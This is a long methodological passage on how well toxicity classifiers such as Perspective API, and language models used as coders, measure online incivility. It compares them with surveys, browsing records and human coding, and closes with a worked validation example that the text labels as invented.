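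If the difference is real, the number of posts could explain it. With k = 16 again, reliability is 0.97 for 499 comments and 0.33 for eight posts. With eight posts per person, a correlation of 0.34 on Reddit would shrink to 0.34 × √(0.33 ÷ 0.97), or about 0.20. This is close to the earlier result, but the value of k is invented and the two studies differed in other ways. Cerulli and colleagues used comments on every subject, did not weight the scores by posting frequency, and asked about incivility directly.

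The correlation is harder to interpret because, in the same study, people who said they were targets of incivility had toxicity scores nearly as high as those of people who said they were uncivil. The two answers correlated at 0.33, which explains some of the overlap. But each answer still correlated with toxicity scores when the other was held constant, at about 0.26 for being uncivil and 0.24 for being a target. Cerulli and colleagues suggest that people who receive abuse return it. People may also spend time in forums where everyone writes harshly, or quote and discuss the abuse they receive, which would raise their scores without making them uncivil. The team did not account for which forums people used.

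Perspective also did no better than LIWC, a much simpler program that counts words. The share of negative words in people's comments correlated with their self-reported incivility at 0.35. Perspective's median score may likewise have picked up general negativity. The median reflects a person's typical comment, which for most people is presumably not uncivil, so it is a poor measure of how often they insult someone. The team also calculated the share of comments scoring above 0.5, which is closer to what people were asked in the survey, but this measure does not appear among the significant results.

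The survey's 13-item trolling scale matched the toxicity scores less well than the single question did. It asked how often in the past five years people had, for example, used profanity or insulting language towards a stranger online for no reason. The items were consistent with one another (alpha was 0.86), and the scale correlated with self-reported incivility at 0.37. But its correlation with median toxicity was weak and was not statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests. The same was true of personality traits such as sadism and psychopathy. Two survey measures may agree partly because people are equally frank or guarded in answering both, which wouldn't make either measure correlate with the toxicity of their comments.

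*Social media users experience more political hostility*, a cross-country study, relies on self-reports because they "correlate highly with hostile behaviour on social media", a claim it bases on earlier research. Correlations between 0.19 and 0.34 are not high, at least when Perspective measures the behaviour. However, the study's survey avoids some of the problems described above. It defined political discussion at the start and asked about specific experiences in the past 30 days, and researchers could compare answers to such questions with posts from the same period.

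### Separating classifier error from the rest

None of the three studies that used Perspective had people read a sample of each participant's posts and rate that participant's incivility. Doing so would show how much of the gap comes from the classifier. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to people's survey answers, then

r(survey, scores) = r(survey, coders) × r(coders, scores),

where all three measures describe people, not single posts. Suppose that the scores correlate with the coders' ratings of people at 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.20 between the survey and the scores would then imply a correlation of only 0.25 between the survey and the coders. Most of the disagreement would come from people's answers, or from a poor match between the questions and the posts, and a better classifier would hardly help. For classifier error to reduce a correlation of 0.60 to 0.20, the scores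 would have to correlate with the coders' ratings at only 0.33.

Such a study is feasible. Coding 50 random posts from each of 200 people would mean reading 10,000 posts, about a quarter as many as Bianchi and colleagues' students labelled.

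## Testing the scores against people's reports of the incivility they see

Researchers can also ask people how much incivility they see online and compare the answers with scores for what was on their screens. This is harder than testing reports of people's own speech, because each person's feed is different and vanishes as they scroll, so researchers have to record it at the time. People's own posts stay in their accounts, where researchers with permission can collect them years later.

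### Recording a feed

A browser extension can record what people see. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people, whose extensions logged over 11 million items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The team scored the text with the open classifier Detoxify and, for half the experiment's groups, hid everything that scored above 0.3, about 7% of what those users would have seen. The median user's average score was nearly four times that of a user at the 2nd percentile, so feeds differed a lot in ways that people's reports could reflect.

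The extension didn't cover other devices, where even the heavy desktop users the team recruited reported spending 39% of their Twitter time and 44% of their Facebook time. It also logged what a page displayed, much of which people scroll past without reading.

Survey answers cover every device but depend on what people noticed and remember. Answers to "How often do you see uncivil comments?" reflect both how many such comments people saw and how much those comments stood out. When the same team showed people single posts, they found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, but a profane post more entertaining. Two posts that both count as toxic may therefore leave very different memories. Sydnor (2018), in *Platforms for Incivility*, presented the same words in different types of media and found that audio and video generally made people more aware of incivility, whereas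 a classifier that uses only the words would score every version the same.

Exposure may also make people less sensitive to toxicity, which would explain why Kumar and colleagues' raters were less likely to call a comment toxic if they had witnessed toxic content before. If so, people with the most toxic feeds will underreport incivility the most, which would weaken any correlation between reports and scores.

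### Three different reports

Studies often treat answers to three questions as measures of the same thing: what incivility the respondent has seen, how uncivil a platform is, and how many of its users are uncivil. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, which covers 18 months of comments from 2020 and 2021, shows that the true answers can differ widely, even on one platform and with one classifier.

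| Report | Closest figure for Reddit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What I saw | Accounts that posted in a thread containing a toxic comment | 55.2% |
| How uncivil the platform is | Comments that were toxic | 0.8% |
| How many users behave this way | Accounts that posted at least one severely toxic comment | 3.1% |

Most people on Reddit run into toxic comments, even though few comments are toxic and few users write them. A researcher who compared people's estimates of how many users see toxic comments with the share of comments that are toxic would wrongly conclude that people exaggerate.

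### Six posts out of 300

Suppose a woman sees 300 posts a day and six of them score above a researcher's toxicity threshold, so the researcher records 2% of her feed as uncivil. She says she sees incivility "often" when asked how frequently she encounters it.

Both are accurate. Six posts a day is 42 a week. If she opens the app ten times a day, sees 30 posts each time, and the six are scattered at random, each visit has a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of including at least one. Even if three of the six are false alarms and she overlooks two of the others, she still notices one uncivil post a day.

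A second user shows why this matters for a correlation.

| | Posts seen a day | Above the threshold | Share of feed | Honest answer to "how often?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 300 | 6 | 2% | Six times a day |
| Second user | 50 | 4 | 8% | Four times a day |

The uncivil share of the second user's feed is four times as large, but he sees fewer uncivil posts. If many people differed in this way, shares would correlate negatively with reports of how often people see incivility, even if everyone reported accurately. Researchers should compare answers about frequency with the number of uncivil posts a person saw in a day or week, and answers about proportion with the uncivil share of the person's feed.

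### Browsing histories from a German election

*Incivility in Comparison* (Schmidt, Stier and Otto, 2024) combined surveys of 739 people during the 2021 German federal election with detailed records of their web browsing. The records included the public Facebook posts and tweets that participants saw, which the team scored for incivility using Perspective.

Participants' exposure to incivility depended mainly on where they were reading and on the topic, and their personal characteristics predicted it less well. Incivility was particularly strong on Twitter, and on both Twitter and Facebook it was more common in comments than in original posts. Content about politics and politicians was also more uncivil.

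Perspective scores German texts too high, so their absolute scores mean little, but comparisons between German texts are safer. The study also recorded only public Facebook posts, so it missed anything participants' friends shared privately.

Schmidt and colleagues had the data needed for a direct test: a scored record of what people saw and survey answers from the same people. But their main findings relate the scores to platforms, content and personal characteristics, not to participants' estimates of the incivility they had seen. The study therefore shows where Perspective detects incivility in people's browsing, but not whether those people noticed it.

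### Guessing how many users are toxic

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) tested the third kind of report. They explained to 295 Americans how earlier research had used Perspective to find toxic comments on Reddit, then asked what share of active accounts had posted at least one over 18 months. The average guess was 38% in this sample and 41% across three samples. The researchers compared the guesses with the 3.1% in the table above, which made the 41% average appear to be a 13-fold overestimate.

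That benchmark depends on the strict rule described earlier, which requires at least one comment to score above 0.9 for severe toxicity. The Reddit researchers chose the rule for its precision and warned that it would undercount toxic comments. On 16,000 comments that people had rated, the rule had a precision of 0.75 but an F1 of only 0.02. Those figures imply a recall of about 1%, so the rule missed roughly 99 of every 100 comments whose typical rating was "moderately toxic" or worse.

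Lee and colleagues recalculated the benchmark with lower thresholds. The last column divides the average guess of 41.5% by each result.

| Severe toxicity threshold | Accounts above it at least once | Guess ÷ benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 13.9% | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 29.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 1.3 |

People guessed too high at every threshold, but lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the error from 13-fold to threefold. The size of the misperception therefore depends mostly on the threshold.

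The lower thresholds also introduce errors. For accounts that have never scored above 0.9, most of the comments these thresholds flag are harmless, so many of the additional accounts may have posted nothing toxic. The true share could be well above 3.1% but well below 41%.

Perspective does not explain all of the gap. The same participants guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, but the research they had read about, which used no toxicity classifier for that figure, found 8.5%. Lee and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate the size of many kinds of small groups. Participants' accuracy about Reddit was also unrelated to how much time they spent there, which suggests that they did not base their guesses on counting what they had seen.

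But a more charitable explanation for a guess of about 40% is that people meet users through their comments, so they meet prolific users most often. The 3.1% of accounts that had posted something severely toxic wrote 33.3% of all comments on Reddit, toxic or not. Participants estimated that share at 38%, so they overestimated the number of these accounts but were nearly right about how often they would come across them.

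### Recognising a toxic comment

Perhaps participants guessed high because they had a looser idea of toxicity than Perspective. To check, Lee and colleagues showed 185 people 20 of the Reddit comments, half of which Perspective had classed as severely toxic, and asked them to pick out that half. They measured performance with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

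where the hit rate is the share of toxic comments that a person identified, the false alarm rate is the share of the other comments that they wrongly picked, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives 0. The average was 2.45, with almost no bias towards calling comments toxic or harmless. For someone with no bias at all, that means 89% hits and 11% false alarms, or about 18 of the 20 comments right. The same people then guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic comments, and only eight of the 185 did not overestimate.

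This is good evidence that people understand what a very high severe toxicity score means, but weaker evidence that Perspective detects what people consider uncivil. Participants were predicting the classifier's output rather than giving their own judgment. Comments scoring above 0.9 are also so extreme that almost anyone would recognise them, so the classifier could still miss nearly all of the milder ones.

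People who are highly accurate in the task could also still form very different impressions of a feed. Someone who called 11% of ordinary comments toxic would find toxicity in about 12% of Reddit's comments, while the researchers counted 0.8%. The false alarm rate is probably lower for everyday comments about recipes or football, but even a 2% rate would produce a share more than three times the researchers' figure.

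In a third sample of 611 people, Lee and colleagues told half the participants the low figures. Those participants felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country, though they were no less cynical about human nature. They had read that most people never share toxic content. That remains true of Reddit accounts at every threshold in the table, but the claim that only 3% share it is much less secure.

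### Screenshots from Switzerland

Participants can also record for themselves what they see, including on phones and in private apps. In *Digitale Hassrede in der Schweiz* (2024), Wirz and Blassnig surveyed 2,000 Swiss internet users about hate speech, and 24% said they saw it several times a week or more. The researchers then asked 150 of these people to upload a screenshot every time they came across hate speech over two weeks. The 119 who finished uploaded a median of three screenshots.

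| Survey answer | People | No uploads | 1–2 | 3–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a week | 79 | 17 | 22 | 32 | 8 |
| Daily | 28 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Several times a day | 12 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Wirz and Blassnig conclude that a majority did see hate speech several times a week, while some had overestimated how often they saw it. They were generous in counting three uploads in two weeks as "several times a week". Only four of the 28 people who had said "daily" uploaded roughly one screenshot a day.

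Part of this shortfall would have appeared even if people's survey answers were unbiased. The researchers invited only people who had reported frequent exposure, so the group would include many who had just had an unusually bad week or had guessed too high, while those who had guessed too low were left out. The number of uploads may also understate what people saw, because each upload came with a short questionnaire and one screenshot could show several hateful comments. The diary is therefore better evidence about what people call hate speech than about how much of it they see.

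The researchers coded the screenshots themselves. Of the 564 they analysed, 48% contained hate speech by academic criteria, about 40% were only rude, and 11% were neither hateful nor rude. So someone who reports seeing "hate speech" may be reporting ordinary incivility. Participants rated the hate speech as more serious than the posts that were only rude. But they did not clearly rate the posts that were neither as milder than the rest, perhaps because they knew the context. One such post was an invitation to discuss how "she" eats her ice cream, followed by a nauseated emoji. A text classifier would have no more context for such a post than the coders had.

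Nobody scored the screenshots with Perspective, so the study does not test a classifier directly. It does show how much incivility a scored feed might leave out, since 69% of the uploads came from social media, 18% from news websites and 6% from messaging apps.

The survey also included an experiment that separated perception from exposure. Wirz and Blassnig showed people invented statements and randomly varied which group each one attacked. Participants rated how far each statement counted as hate speech on a five-point scale. Members of the attacked group gave insults an average of 4.18, and everyone else gave them 3.85. For rude statements, the averages were 3.55 and 3.24. Two people with identical feeds could therefore report different amounts of hate speech even if both remembered what they saw accurately.

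### The same person on seven platforms

Comparing each person's answers with one another can reduce the effect of such personal standards. Sude and Dvir-Gvirsman (2023) did this in *Different platforms, different uses*, using two surveys of 1,105 and 1,035 Americans who reported how uncivil they found social media platforms, seven in all. An easily offended person will presumably rate every platform as more uncivil, but the differences between that person's ratings should mostly reflect the platforms.

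The ratings varied by platform even after the researchers accounted for differences between users, but people's descriptions of their own incivility varied little across platforms. So people do not seem to judge a platform uncivil just because they are uncivil there themselves.

The ratings may not reflect what people saw. In the second survey, people perceived more incivility on platforms they considered anonymous, and also on those they associated more with a network of people. They may have seen more incivility on these platforms, or they may have expected to see more. Classifier scores for the same users' feeds could help distinguish between these explanations, but Sude and Dvir-Gvirsman relied on surveys.

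### Hiding toxic posts to see who notices

Experiments that change people's feeds come closer to a direct test. If the scores capture the incivility people notice, people should report seeing less of it when high-scoring posts are removed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*) used a browser extension to hide posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that scored above 0.33 for toxicity on Perspective. For some participants, it also hid posts that scored high on an experimental attribute called alienation. Over six weeks, 7.75% of the content displayed to the control group was above the toxicity threshold, compared with 0.05% for the treated group. The team then asked the 664 participants in its main sample whether their social media experience had changed. On a five-point scale, the treated group's average was 0.03 points lower than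 the control group's, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.17.

The treated group did not report more change, although almost everything above the threshold had been hidden from their desktop feeds. The scores could still capture what people care about. Participants were asked about any change, not incivility specifically, and people may be less likely to notice that insults are missing than to notice an insult. Participants also did about 40% of their Facebook and X browsing on other devices, where nothing was hidden. And a threshold of 0.33 removes many posts that few readers would remember as uncivil.

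People's wider beliefs didn't change with their feeds either. Participants estimated how often various kinds of discrimination occur in everyday life, and the treated group's answers were much the same as the control group's. But hiding the posts did affect the treated group in ways that their answers about change and discrimination didn't reveal. They became lonelier, and their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

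*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a larger experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues, altered people's feeds on the same three platforms and recorded 196 million items that participants saw. Across five new ranking methods, people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences than those with ordinary feeds. But only one method moved toxic posts down, using Perspective's attributes, and it also moved constructive posts up, so the pooled result is weak evidence about whether people notice toxicity.

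These experiments compare groups. No study seems to have correlated the scores of each person's feed with that person's own account of the incivility in it, although the data to do so may already exist. If the true correlation were 0.20, about the size that Hopp and colleagues found for people's own speech, a study with 194 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The German browsing study had nearly four times that many participants.

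Judging by platforms' own experience, we should expect only a modest correlation between the scores and people's reports. Many platforms ask users about a single post while it is on the screen, which avoids most problems of memory, and train models to predict the answers. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that one platform's models typically correlate with users' answers at only about 0.2. Those models were built to predict each user's answer and could use information about the user as well as the post, whereas Perspective has no information about the reader. Asking people about single posts as well as the past week would at least show whether a weak correlation comes from the scores or from what people remember.

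## Choosing and validating an instrument after Perspective closes

Perspective API will stop scoring texts after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the tool because AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool has fallen, and it wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw accepted requests for access only until February 2026, so only researchers who already have access can still score texts with Perspective. Jigsaw will not help them move to another tool.

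After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to rescore a published dataset to check a result, continue a series of scores into 2027, or test sentences to find out why one group's posts score high. Researchers can still have people label a sample of their texts and work out what a score of 0.8 meant in that material, but only if they kept the texts and their individual scores, not just averages.

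A researcher in the middle of a long study should ideally rescore the whole series with a new instrument. If the old posts are gone, the next best option is to score a common set of texts with both instruments before the end of December and estimate how their scores differ. This is less reliable, because a difference measured on this month's posts may not hold for posts from 2018.

### What the review of 241 papers found

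Hartmann and colleagues classified the papers in their survey by how researchers used Perspective. Eighteen papers are general critiques. Of the other 223, 83 test Perspective against other classifiers, 61 use it to evaluate what language models write, 50 use it to measure online discussion, and 29 use it to remove toxic text from language models' training data.

One of their main criticisms is that researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without acknowledging that these are different things. Their best evidence on incivility comes from Gervais and colleagues, who found that Perspective's F1 on tweets from Congress did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. But the criticism is too harsh on two of the studies they name. Kim and colleagues limited their conclusions to tone and word choice, and Frimer and colleagues defined incivility as language that observers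 find rude, which is close to what Jigsaw asked its raters to judge.

Jigsaw also retrained its models without notice and documented so little about its raters that researchers could measure biases but not explain them. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data for new classifiers and then used Perspective to grade those classifiers, so a classifier that copied Perspective's errors would have looked accurate. Anyone choosing a replacement should therefore check where the test labels came from.

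Hartmann and colleagues caution that a short list of known faults is not evidence that a tool is better. Outsiders could find Perspective's faults because Jigsaw published training data, technical papers and its own tests for bias. They found fewer faults in closed commercial tools partly because they could not inspect those tools.

They set out ten requirements for a successor but did not test one or estimate what it would cost. Five are technical: a successor should have a fixed, citable version, state what it measures and where that stops applying, take context into account, give scores that reflect how much people agree, and report its accuracy separately for each language. The other five concern governance: independence from any vendor, open data and weights, a definition developed with the communities affected, regular outside audits, and funding from several institutions. A single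 research team can meet most of the technical requirements, but the governance ones need organisations that don't yet exist for this purpose.

They also saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but no texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, some of which may have lost records. Researchers can use the archive to see how a new classifier differs from Perspective, but it should not be the standard of accuracy, because that would reward classifiers for reproducing Perspective's mistakes.

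### Ready-made classifiers

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the labelled comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages to Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Researchers can download it and keep the same version, which avoids silent retraining but does not narrow the gap between toxicity and incivility.

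Researchers are already continuing the practice of treating a toxicity score as a measure of incivility with new tools. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) uses the overall score from a downloadable toxicity model to measure "the general level of incivility", and justifies this partly by noting that many others have done so.

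Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, released another open classifier, built on the language model DeBERTa. They trained it on 1.8 million of Jigsaw's Civil Comments and on altered copies with the kinds of misspellings people use online. Its scores correlated with Perspective's at 0.87, so it is probably the closest of these options to a direct substitute in English.

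They also compared several models on two sets of human ratings. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the ratings.

| Model | Civil Comments | Kumar and colleagues' comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Perspective | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Detoxify ("unbiased" version) | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.27 | 0.56 |

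The first three models learned from Jigsaw's labels and predict those labels best. GPT-4o and Llama, which were given Jigsaw's definition in a prompt but were not trained on its labels for this test, came closer to the judgements of a different group of people than those three did. Part of that advantage probably comes from how the comments were sampled. Kumar and colleagues took half of their comments from a narrow range of Perspective scores, which lowers Perspective's correlation with the ratings and presumably that of similar models.

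Commercial moderation services are a weaker choice for research. OpenAI's is free, but it has thirteen fixed categories, and its model name always points to the latest model. Researchers who use it would depend on OpenAI as they did on Jigsaw.

Moderation decisions are also a poor substitute for incivility labels, because deciding whether to publish a comment is different from judging whether it is civil. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, had 863 registered users of an American publisher's site judge comments that involved violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or the exposure of private details. The users would have published about two-thirds of them. Their choices were closer to those of the site's AI system than to those of its professional moderators, and disagreement was especially common over hate speech. Some users who wanted to publish a comment cited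 free speech, which is compatible with finding the comment uncivil.

### Language models as incivility coders

A researcher can instead give a general language model a written definition of incivility and ask it to label each text. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared such labels with human coding.

Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality*, tested more than 50 measures, including word lists, trained classifiers and language models, on 3,862 hand-coded comments about news videos. The newer methods generally did better, but results varied widely even among models of the same type. According to the supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, GPT-4 Turbo had a macro F1 of 0.78 for incivility and the largest Llama 3.1 model tested had 0.75. Those figures come from the part of the data that the team used to compare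 prompts and models. Agreement among the human coders was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for uncivil texts and the F1 for civil ones. It is usually higher than the F1 for uncivil texts alone, because civil texts are common and easy to label. A classifier that scores an F1 of 0.33 on uncivil tweets and 0.97 on civil ones would have a macro F1 of 0.65. The result from Gervais and colleagues is therefore not directly comparable with the figures for language models.

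In *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, Motte (2025) gave five models the same instructions for finding disrespectful or aggressive language in tweets from Congress, excluding criticism expressed civilly. Performance still varied widely by model, with macro F1 ranging from 0.70 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.90 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Random guessing scored 0.47.

Motte's figures probably overstate performance in ordinary use. Two assistants coded 300 tweets, but the test included only those on which they agreed, which removed the hardest cases. Törnberg and Chueri show the effect of this choice with a program that sorts tweets by topic. Its kappa was 0.80 on tweets where two coders agreed. On all the tweets, it was 0.78 against one coder and 0.71 against the other.

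Törnberg and Chueri report that GPT-4.1 identified severe incivility with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.65, for an F1 of 0.73. These are presumably estimates for the full set of tweets, since their error counts by party imply a precision of about 0.92 and a recall of about 0.81 within the coded sample. Agreement was similar across most languages but lower in Greek, where kappa was 0.63 on only 46 tweets.

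They argue that these errors make their findings on the radical right conservative estimates, because the model missed severe incivility in 13.5% of the coded tweets from such parties and wrongly found it in 6.4%, a net undercount of 7.1 percentage points. But the net undercount was 6.9 points for social democrats and 10.2 for liberals, so the errors could exaggerate the gap between the radical right and liberals.

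They also released a downloadable classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller multilingual language model. They trained it first on GPT-4.1's labels and then on 1,695 tweets that people had coded. Its macro F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4.1, but it classed 8.0% of all tweets as severely uncivil, against GPT-4.1's 5.1%. Its labels show the same upward trend, but they don't independently confirm it because the classifier learned largely from GPT-4.1. Of the existing tools, it comes closest to combining a fixed version with a stated definition of incivility, though it has been validated only on tweets by parliamentarians.

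Other results are less favourable to language models. *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance* (2025) found that GPT-4 missed coded insults, misread acronyms and emojis, and confused attacks on a person with attacks on what the person said. *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (2025) found that a trained network predicted crowd workers' incivility labels better than twelve language models did. A model trained on one crowd's labels can learn that crowd's habits, including ones that no definition mentions.

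Most of these tests used models that are now a year or more old, so they may understate what current ones can do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5. In that study, 13 models and three doctoral students labeled texts from 14 political science studies. Twelve of the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and the exception was an older, weaker model. The models also tended to disagree on the same texts that divided people. The students were not allowed to discuss difficult cases, so the study shows that models can match people who carefully apply a written rule, but it doesn't show whether they can match a team that has trained together for weeks.

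| Instrument | What it measures | Fixed version? | Languages | Evidence on incivility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's toxicity | Yes | 7 | Indirect, from toxicity ratings |
| Hanley and Durumeric's DeBERTa classifier | Jigsaw's toxicity | Yes | English | Indirect, from toxicity ratings |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Thirteen categories chosen by OpenAI | No | Test each one used | Categories designed for another purpose |
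| Törnberg and Chueri's XLM-RoBERTa classifier | Hostile, disrespectful or contemptuous political language | Yes | More than 20 | Direct, for parliamentarians' tweets |
| Language model with a written definition | Whatever the definition covers | Yes if downloadable, otherwise only while the company offers that version | Test each one used | Direct, but varies by model and material |

A language model can't classify texts that another tool has already discarded. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) used Perspective to select the 10% of comments with the highest scores and had GPT-4.1 identify whom each one attacked. Any sarcastic attack that Perspective scored below that cutoff never reached GPT-4.1.

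### What a written definition settles

The three invented posts from the first section show how a definition can affect scores. Törnberg and Chueri gave GPT-4.1 a scale from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil), with examples and ten rules. The friend's "Holy shit, Maria, what a speech" would score at least 1, because their rules count all profanity as at least mildly uncivil. The mock praise for "our great economist" would probably also score 1, because their examples include "another brilliant idea from...". The polite suggestion that naturalised citizens should not vote could score 3, because they put excluding whole groups from politics in the top category.

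Readers can see these decisions and object to them, which they could not do with Perspective. They might object that friendly swearing isn't uncivil at all, or that the scale mixes rudeness with intolerance, so a rise in the top score could mean more threats or more calls to exclude a group. According to the paper, its concept does not cover hate speech as such, but the instructions assign hate speech a 3.

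*Beyond Hate* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling incivility, defined mainly by tone, separately from intolerance. In the 2,030 memes its annotators coded, the two often occurred together, but each also occurred alone. A researcher using a language model can also label them separately by asking one question about incivility and another about intolerance for each text.

A model given a definition of incivility may still label texts by what it has learned to associate with the word. To test for this, Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, suggest replacing the category names with meaningless codes while leaving the definitions unchanged. If the model then labels many texts differently, it was relying on the names.

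Written rules also tend to leave out what coders learn by talking to one another. Tai and Li describe a codebook for politicians' statements that gave an alpha of 0.78 among coders trained by its author, but about 0.43 among outsiders who had only the published text. A language model, like the outsiders, has only the written text. When a model disagrees with human coders, Tai and Li recommend reading five to ten of the disputed texts to find out whether the model ignored a clear rule, the human label was wrong, the rule was unclear, or the definition left the case undecided. Better prompting can fix the disagreement only when the model ignored a clear rule.

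Small choices in the instructions can change the results too. Törnberg and Chueri told GPT-4.1 to choose the lower score when unsure, which presumably helps explain why its precision was higher than its recall. They sent 50 tweets in each request, so a tweet's score could depend on the others in the request. They also withheld each politician's name and party to prevent bias, but hashtags and slogans would often have revealed the party.

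Commercial models change or disappear, as Perspective did. Recording the exact version shows others what a researcher used, but they can repeat the measurement only while the company offers that version. Researchers can avoid this risk by using a model whose weights they can download.

Finally, someone has to choose the definition of incivility. A clear definition can lead a dozen models to agree that teasing is uncivil, but their agreement doesn't show that people in a forum experience it that way. A study of what those people find uncivil should include some of them as coders.

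### Validating a replacement, step by step

The study below and all its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether people are more uncivil on a football forum than on a housing forum. The data are 100,000 comments by 200 people from each forum. The instrument is a downloadable language model that uses a definition of incivility to score each comment from 0 to 100.

The researcher first writes the definition. A comment is uncivil if it shows disrespect for a person or group. Friendly swearing, harsh criticism of a decision, and insults quoted to condemn them do not count. Denying a group equal rights gets a separate label. Three coders, two of whom follow football, apply this to 100 practice comments and reach an alpha of only 0.55. They disagree mostly about teasing between rival fans. The researcher adds a rule that mocking a team is civil but insulting its supporters is not,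 and alpha rises to 0.74 on another 100 comments. The model gets exactly the same text as the coders.

The researcher then runs the model on every comment and uses the scores to choose which ones to code, so that the sample includes enough uncivil comments. From each forum, the researcher draws 600 comments scoring below 30, 200 scoring from 30 to 69, and 200 scoring 70 or more. The researcher codes the most comments from the low range because it contains nearly all the comments, so even a small share of uncivil ones there would be a large number.

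The coders label all 2,000 comments without seeing the scores. For each comment, the researcher gives both the coders and the model the comment it replies to. The majority judgement becomes the final label, but the researcher keeps all three judgements to show which comments the coders disagreed on.

The researcher then sets aside 1,200 of the coded comments and uses the other 800 to choose a threshold, weighting each range by its size in the full data. A threshold of 30 gives a precision of 34% and a recall of 85%. A threshold of 70 gives 60% for both. At 70, the model flags 6,000 comments across the two forums, close to the estimated true number of 6,025, because false flags and missed comments almost cancel out. The researcher chooses 70 and makes no further changes to the prompt.

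The 1,200 comments set aside now provide the test, separately for each forum.

| | Housing forum | Football forum |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 70 or more | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Uncivil among those coded | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Scored 30 to 69 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Uncivil among those coded | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Scored below 30 | 95,000 | 90,000 |
| Uncivil among those coded | 2 of 400 | 2 of 400 |
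| Estimated uncivil comments | 2,975 | 3,050 |
| Precision at 70 | 80% | 50% |
| Recall at 70 | 54% | 66% |

The model flagged 4% of comments in the football forum and 2% in the other, which suggests that the football forum is twice as uncivil. But the coders labeled almost the same share of comments uncivil in both forums. Half of the football comments that the model flagged were civil, perhaps because it still flagged swearing and teasing despite the rules. The threshold looked well balanced only because the overcount in the football forum cancelled out an undercount in the other.

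If the study also scores each person, those scores need their own test. The coders read 50 random comments by each of 80 people, half from each forum. For each person, the researcher compares the share the coders call uncivil with the share of the person's comments that the model flags. The correlation is 0.47 after subtracting each forum's average.

The share of each person's comments that coders marked uncivil is unreliable, because 50 comments contain only one or two uncivil ones on average. If people's true shares have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the reliability of the coders' shares is about 0.61. Correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.47 ÷ √0.61 = 0.60. Researchers could use such scores to test whether age is related to incivility in a large sample, but the scores are too inaccurate to identify the rudest members of a forum.

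The Rogan–Gladen correction gives estimates of 2.98% for the housing forum and 3.05% for the football forum when the researcher uses each forum's own error rates. If the researcher uses one set of error rates for both forums, the corrected estimates are 1.3% and 4.7%, which are further from the truth than the uncorrected ones.

The corrected difference is 0.08 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.0 to 1.2. The researcher can report that the apparent doubling was mostly due to the model's error, but not that the forums are equally uncivil. About two-thirds of the variance in this estimate comes from the lowest range of scores, where the coders found only four uncivil comments among 800. Coding more low-scoring comments would narrow the interval more than improving the prompt would.

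The last step is to archive the model's weights, the prompt and settings, the date, the unrounded score of every comment, each coder's labels and the sampling weights. If privacy or a platform's rules prevent publishing the texts, the researcher can publish identifiers instead, but others can then recover only the comments that are still online. Törnberg and Chueri published the identifiers and labels of every tweet they classified and each coder's scores for the validation sample, so other researchers can choose a different threshold without running GPT-4.1 again, or test a newer model against the same human labels once GPT-4.1 is no longer available.
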